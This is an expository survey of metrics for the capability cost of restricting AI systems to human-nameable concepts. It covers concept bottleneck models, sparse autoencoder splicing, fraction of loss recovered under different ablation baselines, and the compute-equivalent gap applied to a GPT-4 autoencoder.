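# Metrics for the capability cost of restricting AI systems to human concepts

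## What the cost of a human-concept constraint is

A human-concept constraint requires an AI system to compute its answers from concepts that people can name, or requires that such concepts be enough to reconstruct what the system computes internally. For example, a program that grades arthritis from knee x-rays might have to work only from a list of findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A radiologist could then check each finding and correct any mistakes. The allowed concepts form the constraint's concept vocabulary. If the vocabulary omits something in the x-ray that the program would otherwise have used, the program grades less well, and that drop in performance is the capability cost of the constraint. Researchers have several metrics for this cost, and two of them can give different results for the same model, partly because they compare different things and partly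 because no experiment measures the cost directly.

### Activations, loss and concept models

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which process an input in a series of layers. At each layer, the network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the input. In a language model, each position is a token, which is a word or part of a word. Ordinary training doesn't require the numbers in an activation to correspond to concepts that people have words for.

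A language model learns to predict the next token, and its cross-entropy loss measures how badly it does so. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and expressed in nats per token. At a loss of 2 nats, the geometric mean of its probabilities for the correct tokens is about 13.5% (e^−2). A rise of 0.1 nats lowers that mean by roughly a tenth.

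The most direct way to impose a human vocabulary is the concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes it as f(g(x)), where one network, g, turns the input x into a score for each named concept, and a second, f, turns the scores into an answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built one bottleneck for knee x-rays, with 10 clinical findings as concepts, and another to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. People must label the training examples with both concepts and answers.

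A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a finished network, without concept labels. It rebuilds each activation from a few active units, called latents, out of a large learned dictionary. Each latent has a direction in activation space, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) describes several autoencoders trained for Google's Gemma-2-2B, and one of them has 64 of its 18,432 latents active at a time. To test a reconstruction, researchers splice it into the model in place of the original activation, let the model run on, and record how much the loss rises.

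### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more computation on training. The usual description is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α),

where C is the training compute, A and α are positive constants fitted to a family of models, and E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted curves of this shape to models of images, video and mathematics. They read E as the entropy of the data, its built-in unpredictability, and the other term as the divergence between the model's predictions and the true distribution. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) likewise equates the floor with the loss of the best possible predictor.

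For images of 8 by 8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues estimated E at 3.13 nats per token and α at 0.19. They could not estimate E for language. Their curve for language is a power law without E, with an exponent of 0.048, so doubling the compute reduces the loss by only about 3.3%. Exponents also vary between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

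### Defining the cost

The cost of a constraint is the best performance achievable without it minus the best achievable with it, given equal resources. When performance is measured by loss, the subtraction is reversed because lower loss is better. If L*(C) is the lowest loss any model can reach with compute C, and L*_V(C) is the lowest for models that must work through the vocabulary V, then the cost is L*_V(C) − L*(C).

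In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) formalized this idea for classifiers. They assume only that someone has marked a subset of the available classifiers as interpretable, and leave open what makes them so. The best classifier in the subset cannot beat the best one in the whole set, so the cost is never negative, though it can be zero. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a constraint reduces accuracy only if none of the accurate models satisfies it.

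Measured gaps are still sometimes negative, meaning that the constrained model did better. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues' standard network had a root-mean-square error of 0.441 in the arthritis grade, while their jointly trained bottleneck had 0.418. One explanation, from Dziugaite and colleagues, is that a learner with a smaller set of models to choose from has less room to overfit its training data, which can outweigh the loss of choice when data is limited. Another is that the bottleneck had concept labels to learn from and the standard network did not. When Koh and colleagues gave a network the same labels as an extra training target, without forcing its answer through them, its error fell to 0.425, which is within the experiment's noise of the bottleneck's. On the birds, the same change lowered the unconstrained error from 17.5% to 16.2%, so the joint bottleneck, at 19.9%, trails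 by 3.7 percentage points instead of 2.4.

The definition refers to two optima, the best constrained loss and the best unconstrained loss, and experiments reach neither. A trained model's loss is only an upper bound on the best loss for its kind of model, and subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't bound the difference between the optima. The measured gap equals the cost plus the constrained model's excess loss over its optimum, minus the unconstrained model's excess loss over its own. Developers have tuned ordinary networks for years and have worked much less on constrained ones, which probably biases measured gaps upward.

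### What a measured gap contains

Part of a capability gap arises because the vocabulary has no entry for something the task needs. Another part comes from encoding and decoding errors, where the encoder misidentifies concepts that are in the vocabulary or the decoder converts them inaccurately back into activations. The rest arises because the model was not trained to work through the constraint.

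An invented example shows how these parts add up. A network sorts 1,000 apples into good and bad and gets all of them right. The vocabulary has two concepts, "bruised" and "green", which are enough to sort 900 of the apples correctly. The other 100 depend on a pattern of gloss for which growers have no word, and half of these are good. Even with perfect concept values, the best rule gets only 50 of them right, for a total of 950. The encoder then misses bruises on 40 apples, and each miss causes a sorting error, which leaves 910. The later layers of the finished network were trained to use a value for gloss. Without it, they missort 60 more apples that a rule fitted to the two concepts would have sorted correctly, which leaves 850. The measured gap is 15 percentage points. Retraining the later layers would recover 6 points and a better encoder 4, so if a better encoder is attainable with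 the same resources, the cost of the constraint is 5 points.

Researchers can break down a real gap in this way only if they know which concepts the task depends on. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented task for this reason. Its networks sort pictures of robots into two types, which the experimenters defined by a rule about body parts. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy. A bottleneck network limited to the concepts that annotators would list from the training pictures reached 77.6%, and 85.7% once the experimenters corrected its concept values. The remaining 2.3 points come from a missing concept, whether a foot is pointed or flat. The list included only six specific foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had feet of other shapes.

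That 2.3-point gap understates the effect of the missing concept, because the corrections give the bottleneck information that the ordinary network had to extract from the picture. With the same corrections, a bottleneck that used the concepts of the true rule reached 92.0%, 6.3 points higher than the bottleneck missing a concept.

In language models the parts overlap, unlike in the apple example, where each error falls on a different apple and the parts add up. Chen and colleagues kept a sparse autoencoder fixed and briefly retrained the language model around it, which closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, kept the language model fixed and briefly retrained the autoencoder, which closed 20 to 50%. Doing both gained little over doing one. Either kind of retraining could correct much the same error, so whether that error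 is counted under coding or adaptation depends on which retraining is done first.

### Three places to measure

**Splicing into a finished model** takes little compute because the model under study needs no new training, but its gap includes all three parts. A very large share of that gap can come from lack of adaptation. When Chen and colleagues spliced seven autoencoders at once into Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 7.83 nats. It fell to 2.78 after they adapted the model to the autoencoders. A reader who saw only the first figure would have concluded that the autoencoders discard almost everything the model knows. However, adaptation must not loosen the constraint. Karvonen points out that changes to the layers before an autoencoder can lower the loss by letting more latents become active, unless the design fixes how many can be active.

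**Training under the constraint** removes most of the adaptation part and leaves the vocabulary and coding parts, plus any difficulty the constraint adds to training. In *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), a language model that predicts through a concept path still performs worse than a matched model without one. The concept-path model often gets the local grammatical frame right but has more trouble with the exact word.

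Such a gap may arise even when the vocabulary is sufficient for the task. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attribute labels, so the true labels identify the species as long as no two species share a complete set. Yet when they trained f and g separately, the error was 24.0%, against 17.5% for the standard network. If the true labels do identify the species, the 6.5-point difference comes from errors in reading attributes off photographs and from training f on true labels but using it on predicted ones, rather than from missing attributes in the vocabulary.

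**Analysing the information in the concepts** means estimating how well the best possible decoder could recover the answer, or the model's own output, from the concept scores alone, without the rest of the model. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) calls concepts sufficient if their scores keep everything that the output depends on. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) shows how this analysis relates to splicing. The error of the best predictor that reads the concept scores is at most the error of the actual decoder followed by the model's own later layers, because that combination is one of the possible predictors. The difference between the two is the error added by the decoder and the unadapted layers. Both errors include the encoder's mistakes, because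 the scores come from the encoder. Nobody has the best possible decoder, so researchers train a flexible network in its place, and a poor result may reflect the concepts or the training.

### Constraints that bind and constraints that do not

All of this assumes that information can reach the output only through the named concepts. Many concept models deliberately include a residual channel that carries whatever those concepts miss. Debot and Marra (2025) observe in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that such models often match ordinary networks regardless of which concepts they use. In the extreme case, the output depends only on the residual channel and the concepts have no effect. We then can't infer anything about the concept vocabulary from a small performance gap between the concept model and an ordinary network. To address this,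 Debot and Marra run the model a second time in a "bottleneck mode", which replaces the channel's content with a value that does not depend on the input.

The language models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) have an open design, in which information can bypass the named concepts. Each activation is split into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder, which is whatever the other two leave over, so the three parts sum to the original activation. The small, fixed cost the paper reports comes from its training recipe, and the cost could be larger if everything had to pass through a vocabulary of concepts.

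A constraint can also accidentally fail to restrict a model. A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and the difference between 0.81 and 0.83 can encode information unrelated to the concept. Researchers call this leakage, and it gives *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) its title. Skirzyński and colleagues found a clear case in a bottleneck whose concept labels came from an image-and-text model. Correcting its concept values lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the bottleneck's own scores to yes or no, which changes no concept, lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Leakage also makes the bird results hard to interpret. Training f and g together cut the error from 24.0% to 19.9%, but the error rates don't show whether the two networks adapted to each other or g learned to pass on more than the attributes.

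Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, and that some leakage is needed for a model to be accurate and still respond properly to corrections. That is a reasonable case for building leaky models, but the performance gap between a leaky model and an unconstrained one tends to understate the cost of the concept constraint.

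Human vocabularies also differ from machine-learned dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder learns its latents by optimising for accurate reconstruction from few active units, and people try to name them afterwards. Its loss gap measures how much performance is lost by using that sparse dictionary. Where nobody can name a latent, a vocabulary restricted to human words would lose more. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) compares the two kinds directly and finds that a missing concept can distort the concepts people do have. It gives the example of a traveller who knows only the distances to the North and South Poles and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. Going down into the Earth shortens both, which the traveller cannot make sense of without the concept of depth.

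### Does the cost grow, and in what unit?

Developers might accept a cost that stays small as models improve. A growing cost would put increasing pressure on them to drop the constraint, and it would suggest that the models were coming to rely on things people have no words for. A single measurement on one model cannot show whether the cost is growing.

The scaling law shows why it matters whether the gap between constrained and unconstrained models is measured in nats or in compute. Suppose constrained models follow a law of the same form with different constants. If only A is larger, the gap in nats shrinks as compute rises, but the constrained model always needs the same multiple of the unconstrained model's compute to reach the same loss. If only E, the loss floor, is larger, the gap in nats stays constant, but the multiple of compute needed to reach the same loss grows. For example,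 a constant gap of 0.05 nats is 5% of the loss that further compute could still remove when the unconstrained model is 1 nat above its floor, and 20% when it is 0.25 nats above. Once the unconstrained model's loss falls below the constrained model's floor, no amount of compute lets the constrained model match it. Telling the two cases apart requires a good estimate of E, which Henighan and colleagues could not obtain for language.

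## Fraction of loss recovered

The fraction of loss recovered is the usual score for a spliced reconstruction. It places the spliced model's loss on a scale between two others, the loss of the intact model and the loss when the activation carries no information at all:

fraction of loss recovered = (L_destroyed − L_spliced) / (L_destroyed − L_original).

The score depends heavily on how the researcher destroys the activation, so a score of 99% on one model can mean more damage than 90% on another.

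### The procedure

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes three runs over the same text, each of which gives an average loss. In the first, the model works normally, which gives L_original. In the second, the researcher splices in the autoencoder's reconstruction at one chosen place in the network, which gives L_spliced. In the third, the researcher instead puts a vector that doesn't depend on the input, usually all zeros, in the same place, which gives L_destroyed. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens for its runs, all held out from the autoencoder's training.

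A score of 1 means that the splice left the loss unchanged, 0 means that the reconstruction was as bad as no information, and a negative score means that it was worse. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports a score above 1 at layer 27 of Google's Gemma-7B. The text used in the evaluation differed from Gemma's training text, and at that site even replacing the activation with its average lowered the loss.

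Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, an entry in a public catalogue of autoencoders, lists all three losses for one reconstruction in Gemma-2-2B. The loss is 2.94 nats for the original model, 3.05 with the reconstruction spliced in, and 12.44 with the activations destroyed. The fraction of loss recovered is therefore (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94) = 9.39 / 9.50, or 98.8%.

A score of 100% doesn't guarantee unchanged predictions, because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. A splice could keep that probability the same but change all the others. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, would show that change. Neuronpedia also reports this divergence, which is 0.10 with the splice and 10.06 with the activation destroyed.

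### Zero ablation, mean ablation and the raw difference

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, a splice raises it to 3, and setting the activation to zero raises it to 13. The score is 10/11, or 91%. If a less damaging ablation gives a loss of 7, the same splice scores 4/5, or 80%. If the ablation gives a loss of 5, the splice scores 2/3, or 67%. The splice raises the model's loss by 1 nat in all three cases.

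Zero ablation, the method behind the 13, replaces the activation with a vector of zeros. The later layers never received such a vector in training, and their output can be worse than a uniform guess. Assigning equal probability to 256,000 tokens, roughly the size of Gemma's vocabulary, gives a loss of 12.45 nats. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues zeroed the activation at layer 13, in the middle of Gemma-7B, the loss was 30.36 nats.

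Mean ablation replaces each activation with the average activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider it a better-justified baseline than zero ablation. An autoencoder with no active latents still outputs a constant vector, and if that vector is near the average, the autoencoder gets credit for it under zero ablation but would score close to zero under mean ablation. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) averages over each batch of text and gives two more reasons to use mean ablation. Zeros can disrupt how the model encodes word order, and they push activations so far outside their normal range that the ablated site looks more important than it is. The average is also harder to beat because it already contains whatever most activations have in common.

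The raw loss difference, L_spliced − L_original, needs no baseline, and in the invented example it is 1 nat throughout. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, uses it as the primary metric, as does Karvonen. However, it has no fixed upper end. A rise of 0.02 nats is trivial at a site essential to the model, but a near-total failure at a site whose ablation would raise the loss by only 0.03 nats.

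### Attention, MLP and residual-stream sites

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. Zeroing one attention output removes only one term from that total, while zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far.

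Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the losses for both kinds of damage. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, where the original loss is 2.543 nats, they look like this, with the score that a splice costing 0.02 nats would get at each site:

| Site | Loss after zeroing | Rise | Score for a 0.02-nat splice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 2.573 | 0.030 | 33% |
| MLP output | 2.688 | 0.146 | 86% |
| Residual stream | 19.589 | 17.047 | 99.9% |

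A residual-stream autoencoder could raise the loss by half a nat here and still score 97%, although that increase is about 17 times the increase from deleting the attention output. The fraction of loss recovered and the raw increase in loss can therefore rank sites in opposite orders. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that residual-stream autoencoders tend to score much higher than those at other sites, while *Gemma Scope* found that they consistently raise the loss more.

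The pattern has exceptions. At layer 27 of Gemma-7B, zeroing the MLP output raised the loss to 26.11 nats, more than twice the loss from zeroing the residual stream there. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing both the layer and the site. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), whose autoencoders recovered about 80% of the loss, advises researchers to record the raw losses as well.

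### The defence of zero ablation

Rajamanoharan and colleagues knew of these problems and used zero ablation anyway. One reason was continuity, since Anthropic's influential 2023 work on sparse autoencoders had defined the score that way. The other is mathematical. They were comparing a new design, the gated autoencoder, which separates the choice of active latents from the estimate of their strength, with the standard design in the same models. For one site in one model, L_original and L_destroyed are constants, so the score is a straight-line function of L_spliced:

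score = L_destroyed / (L_destroyed − L_original) − L_spliced / (L_destroyed − L_original).

A different baseline changes the slope and intercept of the line but can't change which autoencoder scores higher. In the invented example, suppose a second autoencoder has a spliced loss of 2.5. The two autoencoders score 91% and 95% with the baseline of 13, and 67% and 83% with the baseline of 5. With either baseline, the second falls short of 100% by half as much as the first. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' graphs would look the same under mean ablation or the raw difference, except for the numbers on the vertical axis.

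That argument is sound for its purpose, but it assumes fixed constants, and these change from model to model. Zeroing the residual stream near the middle of the network adds 27.8 nats to the loss of Gemma-7B (layer 13) and 8.7 nats to the loss of Pythia-2.8B (layer 12). A splice that adds 1 nat to the loss would therefore score 96.4% in Gemma and 88.5% in Pythia. The scores differ only because zeroing raises the loss more in Gemma. Mean ablation would have the same problem, because the mean-ablated loss also depends on the model.

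The wide scale also hides large differences in capability. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the loss of several unmodified Pythia models on the same text. Pythia-6.9B, with 6.9 billion parameters, had a loss of 2.97 nats, Pythia-1.4B had 3.19 and Pythia-70M had 4.54. With a baseline of 10.7 nats, about what zeroing the middle of Pythia-2.8B gives, replacing Pythia-6.9B with Pythia-1.4B would "recover" 97% of the loss. Replacing it with Pythia-70M, which has a hundredth of the parameters, would recover 80%. An autoencoder for OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but these comparisons suggest that the score alone is only weak evidence of how much of GPT-4's capability survived.

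### Variance explained as a substitute

Variance explained is 1 minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. It is a convenient substitute for loss because researchers can compute it without running the language model's later layers, and autoencoders usually train on squared error already. But squared error weights each direction in activation space by how much the activations vary along it, and the model's predictions may depend heavily on directions with little variance, so variance explained can differ from the fraction of loss recovered. For example, Neuronpedia's autoencoder explains 75% of the variance but recovers 98.8% of the loss.

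Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders of the same design, with 64 active latents, on a range of models. Five of them show how loosely the two measures are connected:

| Model | Variance explained | Variance explained outside the largest direction | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 97.96% | 88.7% | 0.176 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.72% | 71.6% | 0.238 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 |
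| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.17% | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.33% | 78.3% | 0.080 |

Gemma-2-9B has the lowest variance explained but loses the least performance. Delisle and Tan trace much of the distortion to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, these put 99.888% of the variance along a single direction, which the autoencoder reproduces almost perfectly. It misses 33% of the remaining 0.112%, leaving only 0.037% of the total variance unexplained.

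They then removed that direction from the autoencoder's input and added it back to the output. Variance explained barely changed, from 99.963% to 99.976%, but the increase in loss shrank from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. Leaving the largest direction out of the variance calculation gives a less misleading figure for Qwen, but it still doesn't predict how much loss increases across models. Pythia-70M has the best figure in the third column but the second-largest increase in loss.

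The direction of an error matters as well as its size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that replaced an activation with either the autoencoder's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original, so that both had the same squared error. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. This made the autoencoders' errors seem unusually harmful.

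Later work reproduced the result but disputed that interpretation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison and again found that reconstructions did far more harm than random points. They argued that the comparison was unfair because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while purely random errors do not. For a fairer comparison, they built errors of the same length from the difference between two real activations, or between two artificial ones with matching statistics. These errors generally did about as much harm as the reconstructions. The match was close at layer 6, but results at other layers varied considerably. Engels and colleagues say that the effect disappears under the fairer comparison, a slightly stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim make.

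So an autoencoder's errors are probably not much worse than other realistic errors of the same size. The objection to variance explained still holds, because Lee and Heimersheim's two kinds of artificial error were equal in length but had very different effects on the output. Autoencoders trained on the model's predictions have large squared errors but change the output little. Squared error is more informative within a single autoencoder. When Engels and colleagues split the error into a part they could predict linearly from the activation and a part they couldn't, each part raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

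### Adapting the model to the autoencoder

Every score above comes from a model whose later layers were not trained on reconstructions. Chen and colleagues adapted those layers with low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix W and trains only the few parameters in two much thinner matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes Wx + ABx.

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues used *Gemma Scope* autoencoders. They put adapters only into the layers after the splice, so the adapters did not change the number of active latents. They trained the adapters on 15 million tokens to bring the spliced model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the original's. They then measured the loss on a million other tokens, varying the number of active latents, the dictionary size, the layer and the model, up to Gemma-2-27B.

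The adapters reduced the loss gap by 30 to 55% in every setting, leaving gaps of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The improvement was largest for small dictionaries, few active latents and large models, perhaps because the gaps were larger in those cases. An adapter in only the first layer after the splice achieved 88% of the reduction achieved by adapters in every layer after the splice. But the loss increased on 37% of tokens.

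Chen and colleagues found that adaptation brought the activations in the later layers slightly closer to those of the original model. This is evidence against the concern that training on output probabilities might lead the model to reach the right answers through a different computation, which would make the autoencoder a poor description of the original one.

The adapters recovered a smaller fraction of the drop in task scores than of the increase in loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, Gemma-2-2B scored 49.3% originally, 44.2% with the splice, and 45.8% with the splice and adapters. Gemma-2-9B scored 70.0%, 64.2% and 65.7%. In both models, the adapters recovered between a quarter and a third of the lost points.

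The concept vocabulary did not cause the part of the gap that adaptation closed, since the dictionary stayed the same. Further adaptation would probably have closed more, because adapters with more parameters did better and all were still improving when training stopped. The remaining gap still includes the encoder's errors. Karvonen's results suggest that much of the removable error is simple, since a rank-2 adapter on the autoencoder, close to the smallest possible, captured more than half the benefit of retraining the whole autoencoder.

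The fraction of loss recovered would barely reflect gains from adaptation. If adaptation closed half of the 0.11-nat gap in Neuronpedia's example, the score would rise from 98.8% to 99.4%.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not agreed on a baseline. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, defines the score with zero ablation, as do *Beyond Redundancy* and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses the batch mean and also reports the raw difference. This paper and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, from the same year, both call their scores "CE recovered" (for cross-entropy), although they measure different quantities. Delisle and Tan omit the normalised score and report the raw rise in loss alongside each model's original loss.

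Publishing all three losses, as Neuronpedia does, avoids the confusion because readers can then compute either the score or the raw difference. Reports also need to give the number of active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that both of their designs approach a score of 1 once enough latents are active, so a high score means little unless the level of sparsity is stated.

*SAEBench* calls good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary but not sufficient, since small gains in it may not make the latents more useful or easier to interpret. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence for this by comparing fully trained autoencoders with ones that had part of their weights frozen at random values or held near them. The fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but they were significantly better at identifying a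 concept from a single latent in only 21, and at changing the model's behaviour through edits to the latents in only 20.

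## Compute-equivalent gap

The compute-equivalent gap compares a constrained model with smaller ordinary models of the same family. A researcher takes the constrained model's loss and works out how much training compute an unconstrained model would need to reach it. If that is 30% of what the original model used, the share of compute retained, r, is 30%, and the compute-equivalent gap is the missing 70%. Even a model trained with little compute predicts common words and simple grammar well, so doing the same raises a constrained model's r only slightly, while it raises the fraction of loss recovered more.

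### Deriving the share of compute retained

The conversion needs a reference curve, which is the scaling law L(C) = E + A·C^(−α) fitted to unconstrained models of one family. Suppose the original model used compute C₀, and an unconstrained model with compute r·C₀ would match the constrained model's loss. Both losses then lie on the curve:

L_original − E = A·C₀^(−α)

L_constrained − E = A·(r·C₀)^(−α).

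Dividing the second line by the first removes A and C₀ and leaves r^(−α) on the right, so

r = ((L_constrained − E) / (L_original − E))^(−1/α).

A simpler version holds for small gaps. Write g for the gap L_constrained − L_original. Taking logarithms gives ln r = −(1/α)·ln(1 + g/(L_original − E)). When g is small compared with L_original − E, ln(1 + x) is close to x, and

r ≈ exp(−g / slope), where slope = α(L_original − E).

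The slope of the reference curve at the original model is how much the loss falls when a developer multiplies compute by e (about 2.72), a step known as an e-fold. A gap as large as the slope is therefore equivalent to cutting compute by one e-fold, to 37% of the original, and a gap 2.3 times as large is equivalent to cutting it to 10%.

Because r depends exponentially on the gap, adding gaps in nats multiplies the retained shares. Two constraints that each retain 10% would together retain about 1% if their gaps added. Halving a gap increases r to roughly its square root, so 10% becomes about 32%.

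### Sensitivity to the reference curve

Consider an invented model whose loss is 0.8 nats above the floor E, and a constraint that adds 0.1 nats. The result depends heavily on the exponent:

| α | Slope (nats per e-fold) | r, full formula | r, small-gap formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 46% | 43% |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 31% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 9% | 8% |

An error in the floor, E, also changes the estimate. With α still at 0.10, setting E 0.2 nats too low makes the model seem to be 1.0 nat above the floor, and the formula gives 39% instead of 31%. Setting E 0.2 nats too high gives 21%.

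These examples exaggerate the problem because they change one constant and hold the other fixed. In practice, researchers fit α and E to the same measured losses. If E comes out too low, the model seems further from the floor, so α must be smaller for the curve to match those losses. In the example, a floor 0.2 nats too low would go with an α of about 0.08, and a floor 0.2 nats too high with an α of about 0.133. The slope is 0.08 in both cases, and r is 30% and 31% respectively, almost the same as with the correct constants.

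So a researcher must know the local slope well, and can estimate it without a good value for E by training a few models with somewhat less compute than the original. The language curve from Henighan and colleagues has no E term, yet it still implies a slope of 0.048 times the loss, or 0.12 nats per e-fold increase in compute at a loss of 2.5 nats.

The errors stop cancelling when a researcher extends the curve far beyond the models used to fit it. For a model with 1,000 times the compute and the same 0.1-nat gap, the correct constants give 11%, while the fit with the low floor gives 13% and the fit with the high floor gives 7%. Also, a curve fitted to one generation of models may not apply to the next.

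### The 2024 proposal and the objections to it

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, raised the metric in a comment on *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues), an April 2024 AI Alignment Forum post that announced the gated autoencoder. Gao questioned using zero ablation as the baseline, guessing that GPT-2 would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss by that standard while accounting for a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities. Gao suggested measuring the "equivalent compute efficiency hit" instead.

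Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, agreed that zero ablation was a poor baseline but had reservations about the replacement. Nanda liked the idea but thought getting the scaling laws precise enough would be difficult. Conmy objected that the method was expensive because it requires the losses of smaller language models as well as the one under study. He also doubted that results would transfer between sites, because splicing into an attention output barely affects the loss, while splicing into the residual stream affects it most.

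Gao replied that smaller models need little compute compared with the large one, and that many model series already include them. Gao also argued that the dependence on site affects every metric based on reconstruction, because some parts of a model carry more important information than others. Conmy then withdrew the point about sites, saying that anyone could rescale the compute figure to allow for it.

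Rescaling would bring back the dependence on an ablation baseline that the metric was meant to avoid, a drawback the exchange did not cover. As the previous section described, zeroing the attention output at layer 20 of Gemma-7B adds only 0.030 nats. If Gemma-7B had the invented model's reference curve, with α at 0.10, it would retain 69% of its compute with that output deleted and 78% with a splice that adds 0.02 nats. The 78% looks high, but deleting the output entirely scores only nine points lower. Measured in e-folds, the splice loses about two-thirds as much as the deletion, so its rescaled score would be about 33%. The fraction of loss recovered is also about 33%, because e-folds are nearly proportional to nats when gaps are small. It seems better to leave r unscaled, as a measure of how much capability the whole model keeps, and to use another score to compare sites.

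Gao's answer about cost is convincing for a developer that trains a series of models anyway. Outside researchers need a public family of models in several sizes with similar training, and most of the recent frontier models don't belong to one. Nanda's worry about precision is harder to dismiss because r changes so much with the slope.

### The GPT-4 autoencoder

OpenAI soon applied the metric to its own model, GPT-4. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They took the activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, where they expected many features not yet specialised for predicting the next token. Their design keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token and sets the rest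 to zero. In the largest autoencoder, 7% of latents were dead, meaning they had stopped activating.

With the reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues put the 98.2% in a footnote and presented the compute figure as the more natural measure.

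The two figures are compatible. On the invented curve with α = 0.10, a model with 10% of the compute has a loss 0.21 nats higher. If zeroing the activation adds 11.5 nats, which is between the values for Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B in the previous section, a rise of 0.21 nats gives a score of 98.2%.

The 10% figure is hard to check from outside OpenAI because the main text gives neither GPT-4's loss nor the reference curve. OpenAI did have a suitable series of smaller models for the conversion, with the same architecture and training setup as GPT-4. All the experiments used 64-token passages, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. The gap could differ on longer passages.

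Some of the missing 90% of compute was probably recoverable. In experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Karvonen, briefly retraining either the model or the autoencoder closed 20 to 55% of the loss gap. Closing that much of GPT-4's gap would raise its compute share from 10% to between 15 and 35%, while the fraction of loss recovered would rise only to between 98.6% and 99.2%. Nobody has published such a test on GPT-4.

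A larger dictionary would also have helped, but only up to a point. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 autoencoders. Under this law, the error levels off as the dictionary grows, at about 20% of the activations' variance with 32 active latents and about 16% with 512.

The paper acknowledges that many of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning, so the 10% figure also overstates what a model restricted to human concepts would retain.

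### Later measurements

Most later papers on sparse autoencoders still report the fraction of loss recovered or the raw rise in loss. But when a paper gives losses for several models of one family, readers can work out the share of compute themselves. Delisle and Tan give the losses of four Pythia models on the same text, with and without a splice. EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their number of parameters.

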